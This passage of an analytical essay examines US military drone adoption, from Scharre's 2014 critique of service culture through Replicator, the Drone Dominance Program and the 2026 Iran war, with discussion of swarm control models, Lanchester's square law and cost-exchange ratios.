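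The Army accepted the drone but could think of it only as an accessory to the helicopter, and then couldn't admit that the arrangement had failed. In 2016 the head of its aviation centre, Major General Michael Lundy, dismissed the idea of investing in more drones, warning that too many would "start taking away from manned platforms". His warning clearly expressed the attitude Scharre had described. The Shadow also had practical defects. It took a long time to launch, could not fly in weather that an Apache could, and gave busy helicopter crews more to do. Infantry units, however, had valued it as a scout.

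### From Replicator to Drone Dominance

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, launched Replicator, an initiative to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within two years. By the deadline in August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds. Most were Switchblades, small flying bombs that cost around $100,000 each and had performed poorly in Ukraine, where most expendable drones cost under $1,000.

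Replicator is a difficult case for the remedy Scharre proposed in 2014, because it had a deputy secretary pushing from the top, as he had asked, and still produced a poor result. Two officials involved told Steckler that bureaucracy was a key reason. Hicks had avoided a separate budget to move faster, so the money came from the services, which insisted on using their existing contracts. A committee of the services chose the aircraft, and one office then managed the Switchblade's airframe while another managed its warhead.

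The next attempt, the Drone Dominance Program, buys small attack drones through competitions called Gauntlets, in which military operators fly the competing drones. The number of drones delivered is much smaller than the number announced.

| Effort | Target | Orders | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator | Several thousand by August 2025 | Not disclosed in full | Hundreds |
| Drone Dominance, first phase | 30,000 | 22,320 by August 2026 | 13,440 by 25 August 2026 |
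| Drone Dominance, second phase | About 60,000 | Planned in September 2026 | None reported that month |
| Drone Dominance, all phases | Over 200,000 or 340,000 by 2027 | See above | See above |

Roblin (2026) reports in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* that companies in the first phase were supposed to deliver all their drones within four and a half months. After more than five months, three of the 11 companies had finished, and inspectors had not yet accepted some of the drones. According to Breaking Defense, a Department of War official said in June that the department had ordered 30,000 drones, while the programme's website listed 20,000.

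Sources also differ on the overall target. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) puts it at more than 200,000 drones by 2027, while Scharre's essay puts it at 340,000, for over $1 billion. The drones' quality has improved faster than their quantity. In the first Gauntlet, only 24 per cent of drones flew 10 kilometres, but in the second, all 11 designs that operators tested at long distance flew 15.

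In November, Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026) relayed an official statement that US forces in the Middle East had received more than 25,000 systems that year, worth about $782 million. The Pentagon had moved quickly, but mostly to protect its troops from drones. More than 24,000 of the systems were counter-drone defences, while only about 1,300 were attack drones and a little over 100 were sea drones.

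### How much culture explains

Roblin attributes the delays of 2026 to a shortage of legally acceptable parts, including motors, batteries, sensors and chips. American law bars the military from using the cheap Chinese components on which Ukraine and Russia depend. The delays are hard to blame on pilots or cavalrymen, since the Pentagon's leaders want small attack drones and have money for them. One manufacturer told Steckler that building drones in the United States was "literally 100 times more expensive". The Pentagon's plan implies a much smaller gap, since $1 billion for 340,000 drones comes to about $2,900 each, roughly three times the upper price for a typical Ukrainian one. Roblin also thinks American unit costs are approaching Ukrainian levels. If so, finding enough parts is now a bigger problem than money.

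Culture may still explain part of the shortage. If the military had ordered small drones steadily from 2014, US suppliers would have had a reliable customer. But they would have been competing with a Chinese consumer industry that sells to the whole world, and even large military orders might not have been enough for them to catch up.

Testing takes time even when a service is willing to adopt a system. The Navy signed a contract for the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an uninhabited helicopter, in 2012, and it flew a year later. But the Navy didn't clear it for operations until 2019, and decided to give it up in 2024. Cutting tests is risky, though. Steckler attributes the Switchblade's trouble with jamming in Ukraine partly to limited initial testing.

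Congress has sometimes blocked changes that a service wanted. For more than a decade the Air Force tried to retire the Global Hawk and spend the money on a drone more resistant to jamming, but appropriations committees repeatedly refused because they were not satisfied with the plans for replacing it.

In a Hoover Institution conversation, Jacquelyn Schneider explains the Pentagon's purchases differently. She points to the beliefs that Americans will support only wars with few US casualties and that the right technology brings a sudden leap in military power. Her account covers the purchases that Scharre's leaves out, since the services' identity helps to explain what they refused but does little to explain why they wanted Predators at all.

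In 2007 Gates made armoured vehicles a priority, and the military fielded 10,000 of them in about a year and a half. Three years later he could not get the Air Force to spend $50 million on multi-aircraft control. Scharre doesn't draw this contrast, but it may be the best evidence that culture mattered. Roadside bombs were killing soldiers, so the vehicles were more urgent than better drone controls. Still, the military could evidently buy equipment quickly when people wanted it to. It did so again with LUCAS, an attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed, which a small company took from a $30 million contract to combat in less than a year.

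### Scharre's view in 2026

In his Foreign Affairs essay, Scharre repeats much of the 2014 diagnosis. He compares how the Army and the Air Force ran their drones, recalls the Navy's resistance to steam, and argues that using a technology well matters more to success than inventing it. He still counts culture among the biggest obstacles.

He is much more pessimistic about the American position than in 2014, when he thought the United States had a fragile lead. Now he says it has no discernible advantage in emerging technologies and will not be able to gain one, which also means giving up the hope behind the third offset strategy. He now sees industry as central to the problem, writing that the country "simply isn't good at building anything cheaply", quickly or at scale. Much of the essay is about artificial intelligence, and he wants the Pentagon to track its computing power and its use of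 AI models as well as its ships and aircraft. Work, now back at CNAS, is similarly gloomy and told Semafor that the US is not ready for the future of guided weapons he had worried about.

Scharre thinks the gap in drone numbers can close because the United States has 140 times Ukraine's GDP and so should be able to nearly match Ukraine's output. But GDP is a poor guide to drone output, since Ukraine can use Chinese parts and pays its factory workers about a tenth of American wages. The difference in GDP shows that the United States can afford the drones, but not that it can build them soon.

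He also credits the Pentagon's current leaders with being willing to break with habit. They went further after his essay appeared. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A four-star officer is to lead it, and it should open by October 2027. Each service will set up its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Army announced an autonomy command within days of Hegseth's announcement.

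If identity is the obstacle, such a command is a sensible response because it could give drone specialists senior posts to aim for and a group of their own. Scharre's essay also describes a risk of such arrangements. Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier but fell behind Japan and the United States between the world wars, partly because it gave naval aviation to the Royal Air Force, which had other priorities. Having components inside each service should make that mistake less likely, but it also keeps each service's drones within that service, where the old preferences are strongest.

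## How Part II's swarms would fight, and what numbers and cost decide

### The case for mass

Scharre's case for swarms begins with the shrinking US force. He pointed out in *Unleash the Swarm* (2015) that between 2001 and 2008 the peacetime budgets of the Navy and the Air Force grew by 22 and 27 per cent after inflation, while the number of ships fell by 10 per cent and the number of aircraft by 20 per cent. Each new model cost so much more than the last that the larger budgets bought fewer of them. Norm Augustine had joked three decades earlier that by 2054 the whole defence budget would buy one combat aircraft, which the Air Force and the Navy would have to share.

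A small fleet also lets an enemy concentrate its missiles on fewer targets. Scharre wanted to divide the work of an expensive vehicle among many cheap ones that are attritable, meaning that a commander can accept losing some. If eight drones carry one weapon each, instead of one aircraft carrying all eight, a single hit removes only one weapon and the force weakens gradually. The enemy also has to use more munitions to destroy the force.

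Large numbers can saturate defences too. Scharre notes that missile batteries run out of missiles, a gun points in only one direction at a time, and even a laser usually needs several seconds on each target. Suppose a ship can stop 40 drones in one attack. If 50 attack, 10 get through, and if 60 attack, 20 get through, so a fifth more drones does twice the damage. Naval analysts model such exchanges with Hughes's salvo equations, which *Drones and the Changing Character of War* (Davis, 2025) applies to cheap drones. A small improvement in defence can also have a large effect, since a ship that can stop 50 drones instead of 40 completely defeats the 50-drone attack.

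Scharre's historical example is the Second World War. In 1944 the Allies built over 51,000 tanks to Germany's 17,800, and more than 167,000 aircraft to the Axis's roughly 68,000. The Allies also had more people and more fuel, among other advantages, so the figures don't show how much the number of machines contributed. Scharre proposed a mix of cheap robots and expensive vehicles, with the expensive ones used for the jobs that need them, rather than replacing everything with cheap robots.

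The argument for swarms depends on the robots staying cheap. *Updating Augustine's Law*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds that autonomous aircraft could be more affordable than crewed fighters, but cites the Air Force's Low-Cost Attritable Aircraft effort as a warning. Better sensors, longer range and protection against jamming each look reasonable individually, but all add to the price.

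### What coordination adds

Scharre defines a swarm as many separate elements that coordinate and adapt their movements to act as a whole. "A deluge is not a swarm," he wrote. A hundred missiles on preset courses are a salvo, even if they all arrive at once. If the defender shoots down the missile meant for a radar, the radar survives, and if the first missile destroys a command post, the next one still hits the wreckage. Members of a swarm would detect both events and change targets.

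The idea of swarming predates the robot swarms in Part II. Arquilla and Ronfeldt, in *Swarming and the future of conflict*, describe it as a deliberately structured way to strike from all directions. They place it last in a sequence of ways to fight, after the uncoordinated melee, the massed formation, and manoeuvre by separate formations. Each needs better communication than the one before. Swarming also requires commanders to hand over much of their control and to treat individual fighters as expendable, which makes it hard to do with people, but Scharre thought it ideal for robots.

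Scharre imagined uses beyond attack. Small boats could shift position around a warship as threats appeared. If one drone in a group relaying messages was lost, the others could close the gap. Scattered vehicles could coordinate their radio signals to look like a much larger formation. According to CNAS (2014), Part II's recommendations included defensive boats, several years of experiments with swarms, and trials of amphibious robots for scouting and clearing mines from beaches.

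A swarm could also identify targets by voting. If five drones each identify a vehicle correctly 80 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right about 94 per cent of the time. Independence is hard to achieve because a good decoy would fool all five drones for the same reason, and the vote would then only increase the confidence assigned to a wrong identification.

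### Four ways to control the same search

Scharre (2015) sets out four models of control in *Commanding the Swarm*, from most to least centralised. One of his suggested missions shows how they differ. Suppose 40 small drones must search a road network for mobile missile launchers and report what they find to people, who decide whether to attack.

Under central control, every drone sends its position and what it has seen to one planner, which gives each drone a stretch of road. The planner can quickly divide the work well and keep drones from searching the same road twice. Communicating with the planner takes a lot of bandwidth, especially if the drones send pictures. Jammed drones can't receive new orders, so they can only continue with an old plan or follow a backup rule. An enemy who disables or takes over the planner can cripple the whole search.

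Hierarchical control divides the drones into squads, perhaps five squads of eight, each with a leader. The leaders divide up the roads in their areas and send summaries to a higher controller. This reduces long-distance traffic, and a squad that loses contact with the higher controller can keep searching its area. But if jamming cuts a leader off from its squad, the squad has no leader to coordinate it unless another drone can take over.

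In coordination by consensus, the drones make decisions together by voting or by auction. For example, one drone detects a shape under some trees and requests a second look. Nearby drones bid according to their distance and remaining fuel, the best placed one goes, and the others cover the road it was watching. A bid is only a few numbers, so a low-bandwidth link is enough, though agreement may take several rounds of messages. Jamming could split the swarm into groups that cannot communicate with one another, and two groups might then search the same valley and leave the next one unsearched.

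Emergent coordination needs no messages between drones. Each drone reacts to what it can observe, as birds in a flock do. During a search, a drone might keep its distance from its neighbours, which spreads the swarm out, but move closer when it sees one circling. Ants coordinate in a similar way by leaving scent trails that other ants follow. There is no link between the drones to jam, so the search can continue under jamming. However, the swarm may be slow to find a good pattern, and nobody can predict exactly where each drone will go.

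Even then, jamming can defeat the mission. A drone that finds a launcher still has to report the launcher's position, and the launcher may have moved by the time the message gets through. Scharre's preferred swarm would switch control models as conditions changed, using bandwidth when it was available and falling back on local decisions when it wasn't. That is sensible, but it requires building and testing several control systems, and the means of switching between them, on a vehicle that is supposed to be cheap.

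### What people decide, and how fast

Under all four models, people would choose the mission and its limits. In the launcher search, they would set the area, the kind of target and the losses they would accept. Scharre suggested that if a swarm was too much for one person, one controller could monitor the condition of the vehicles, another could set goals and a third could approve the use of force. Controllers would need training to know when to step in, because a correction that looks sensible from outside can make a swarm perform worse.

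Scharre later worried that combat might become too fast for such approval. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he compared the danger to flash crashes in financial markets, where trading programs react to one another in milliseconds and prices collapse before anyone can intervene. He asked whether a "flash war" could escalate in the same way. Part II had listed speed among the advantages of swarms. If both sides have swarms, each has a reason to stop waiting for human approval, even if both would be safer waiting.

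A financial exchange can halt trading, but no one has similar authority over two enemies at war. Scharre expects it will be decades before war moves faster than people can think, so he isn't describing the drones of 2026. But the question of how people would control such a war has become more pressing. CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) treats it as more fundamental than that year's dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over limits on military use of Anthropic's models.

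### Lanchester's square law

The best-known mathematical argument for numbers dates from the First World War. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, supposed that each side loses units at a rate proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it. If R and B are the sizes of the red and blue forces, and r and b measure how quickly one unit of each destroys its opponents, then

dB/dt = −rR and dR/dt = −bB.

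Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that rR² − bB² stays constant during the fight. Each side's strength is therefore the quality of its units times the square of their number. A force of 200 matches a force of 100 whose units are four times as good, because 200² equals 4 × 100². The number is squared because a larger force both fires more shots and spreads the enemy's shots over more targets.

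RAND researchers used this law in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), which examines quantity against quality as one of the four competitions. They advise the US military to look for uses of AI that exploit mass, deception, resistance to cyberattack and mission command, in which leaders set goals and local units decide how to meet them. In their example, according to ScienceBlog's *Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, 950 simple drones defeat 300 autonomous fighters that are nine times as lethal.

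The law gives the fighters a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones 950², or 902,500. The drones would win with about 304 left, having lost more than twice as many aircraft as they destroyed. The win would be narrow, since 900 drones would have drawn. ScienceBlog says the cheaper swarm wins "every time", but the equations give the same winner each time because they leave out luck.

The ratio of nine comes from 1945, when RAND estimates the German Me 262 jet had about that advantage over the American P-51D Mustang. The researchers think this is probably close to the largest advantage any side could achieve against a capable opponent. They also estimate that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter resembling the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would. Overcoming a ninefold advantage takes three times the numbers, so at that price the larger force would also cost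 less.

This is a strong argument if the law applies, which requires every unit to be able to fire at the enemy throughout the battle and to switch to a new target as soon as the old one is destroyed. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) adds that the classical model describes two isolated forces with no reinforcements and gives fixed outcomes, whereas weather, mistakes and luck can decide a real battle. If the drones could reach the fighters only a few at a time, their strength would grow in proportion to their number instead of its square. The 300 fighters would then match 2,700 drones, and 950 drones would lose badly.

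The result therefore depends on whether cheap drones can reach the fight together, which is hard over the Pacific because longer-range drones cost more. It also depends on organisation. In *Optimising structure in a networked Lanchester Model for Fires and Manoeuvre* (2021), a force with well-designed links for moving its resources beat an equally large one with more firepower. That supports Scharre's emphasis on coordination, although the losing force had a random structure and a real opponent would be better organised. Lanchester's equations fit one-way attack drones poorly because each drone strikes only once, so the salvo sum is a better guide.

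### Cheap guns against cheap drones

In *The Coming Swarm Might Be Dead on Arrival* (2018), the Israeli military analyst Shmuel Shmuel disputed the economic argument for swarms. Shmuel agreed that shooting a $200 drone with a $3 million missile was unsustainable, but questioned why anyone would use the missile. Small drones are slow, fragile and low-flying, much like the early aeroplanes for which armies developed anti-aircraft guns. The computing that lets drones coordinate also lets radars track many small targets and directs the guns' fire.

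Shmuel assumed that a 105-millimetre shell costing $3,000 would destroy any drone within 50 metres of the burst. Military drones then cost from $28,000 to several million dollars, so a shell that caught several could destroy drones worth many times its price. Drone makers could not add speed, range and protection and still keep their drones cheap. Shmuel accepted that guns would need to work with missiles, jamming and a wide network of sensors, and that a single gun would be easy to attack.

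The Dupuy Institute's *Quantity Has A Quality All Its Own* (2018) records the reply Scharre posted on Twitter two days later. He agreed that drones are vulnerable to such defences, but said they "don't have to be survivable" because an attacker can build them cheaply and overwhelm the enemy with mass. This doesn't fully answer Shmuel. If each shell costs less than the drones it destroys, sending more drones only loses more money, unless enough get through to hit something valuable.

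Part of the objection no longer holds at current drone prices. Most expendable drones in Ukraine cost under $1,000, less than a third of the price of Shmuel's shell, so a gun that needs one shell for each drone now costs more to fire than the drones it destroys. A shell could still cost less than its targets if it hit four drones at once, but drones more than 100 metres apart cannot fall within the same 50-metre burst. A swarm converging on a ship would therefore be a much better target for guns than one spread out over roads.

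However, Shmuel was right about the trade-offs. The cheapest drones in Ukraine fly short distances and mostly need a pilot, while longer-range ones cost far more. Defences that don't have to shoot at one target after another would also weaken Scharre's case for saturation more than guns do. CNAS (2025) rates high-power microwaves as the technology most capable of defeating swarms, because a beam can damage the electronics of several drones at once.

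The United States needs these defences to protect its own forces. In *Counter-Swarm* (War on the Rocks, 2015), Scharre warned that enemy swarms might be "the real game-changer" because rivals might adopt them more readily.

### What the Iran war did to the cost argument

The war with Iran tested that warning. As Scharre recounts in Foreign Affairs, the United States carried out more than 13,000 strikes in 39 days, from 28 February to 8 April 2026. Iran still launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region. Its attacks destroyed or damaged at least eight US aircraft, hit several radars and killed seven US service members. When he wrote in June, the Iranian government was still in place and had a stranglehold on the Strait of Hormuz.

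The cost-exchange ratio is what a defender spends to defeat a weapon divided by what the weapon cost the attacker. The EurAsian Times puts a Patriot interceptor at about $4 million and says defenders often use it against Iran's Shahed drones. Estimates of the Shahed's price vary widely, so the table uses two. It also uses an assumed price of $15,000 for a small interceptor drone.

| Defender's weapon | Ratio if a Shahed costs $35,000 | Ratio if a Shahed costs $7,000 |
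|---|---|---|
| Patriot, $4 million | 114 to 1 | 571 to 1 |
| Interceptor drone, $15,000 | 0.4 to 1 | 2 to 1 |

The choice of interceptor matters far more than the uncertainty about the Shahed's price. If each attacking drone costs $35,000, a defender with cheap interceptors spends less than the attacker, which reverses the usual argument for mass. The defender spends about twice as much as the attacker when the drone costs $7,000, though a country much richer than its enemy might accept that.

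These ratios assume that every interceptor hits. If the $15,000 interceptor hits half the time, each kill costs $30,000 on average. If it hits less than about 43 per cent of the time, each kill costs more than the $35,000 Shahed it destroys. The defender also has to pay for radars, crews and launchers, including those kept ready in places the enemy never attacks.

The ratios also leave out the value of what the defender is protecting. Firing a $4 million missile is worthwhile if it saves a radar worth hundreds of millions, and saving a barracks full of soldiers is worth almost any price. The attacker's drone is also worth its cost if it destroys that radar. A better comparison would include the damage each side expects with and without the interception.

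Stockpiles may be the most serious omission. Firing one Patriot at each of Iran's 4,400 drones would have cost $17.6 billion, compared with about $154 million for the drones at the higher price. The United States could afford that, but it could not quickly replace thousands of interceptors, and it needs them for ballistic missiles, which a small interceptor drone cannot stop. A defender can stop every attack for weeks and still run short of interceptors. Destroying drones before launch would reduce the number needed, but the US campaign did not stop Iran's attacks.

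Iran's campaign supports Scharre's claims about mass but provides little support for his claims about coordination. A standard Shahed flies to a position that its crew enters before launch, so 4,400 of them are a deluge by his definition.

### How far weapons coordinate in 2026

Stacie Pettyjohn, who directs the defence programme at CNAS, told The Cipher Brief that a swarm would decide as a whole how to change its operations, without human involvement. It might replace a lost drone with another, or discover air defences and send a wave to attack them. Another expert there called a true swarm "a bridge too far today", though he and others expected swarms to be used in battle soon.

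The weapons in regular use fall well short of this. Steckler judged in August 2026 that swarming technology was still immature, vulnerable to electronic attack and under the control of at least one pilot. That January, the head of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes drone software, called the state of swarming "overstated". His view is more persuasive because a maker of drone software might be expected to exaggerate it.

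Most of the progress has been in the abilities of individual drones. The Fourth Law sells a guidance module for $300. Steckler cites a 2025 estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, although their strikes remain imprecise. The best object-detection models that fit on small devices still perform about 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions. If one drone in a swarm misidentified a tank, it would pass the mistake to the others.

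Steckler's statement that every uncrewed system still needs a human pilot may already be out of date. In June, Small Wars Journal ran the headline "Line Crossed? Fully Autonomous Drones Kill Russian Soldiers". But even a confirmed case would not show that swarms are in use, because a drone can select and attack a target autonomously without coordinating with other drones.

Like Scharre in 2014, Jensen (2026) proposes ways to use swarms in future campaigns. *The Art of Swarming* argues that they could make offensives viable again where massing troops has become deadly, if commanders have a clear idea of how to use them. It explores possible operations in Kaliningrad, the Baltics and the South China Sea.
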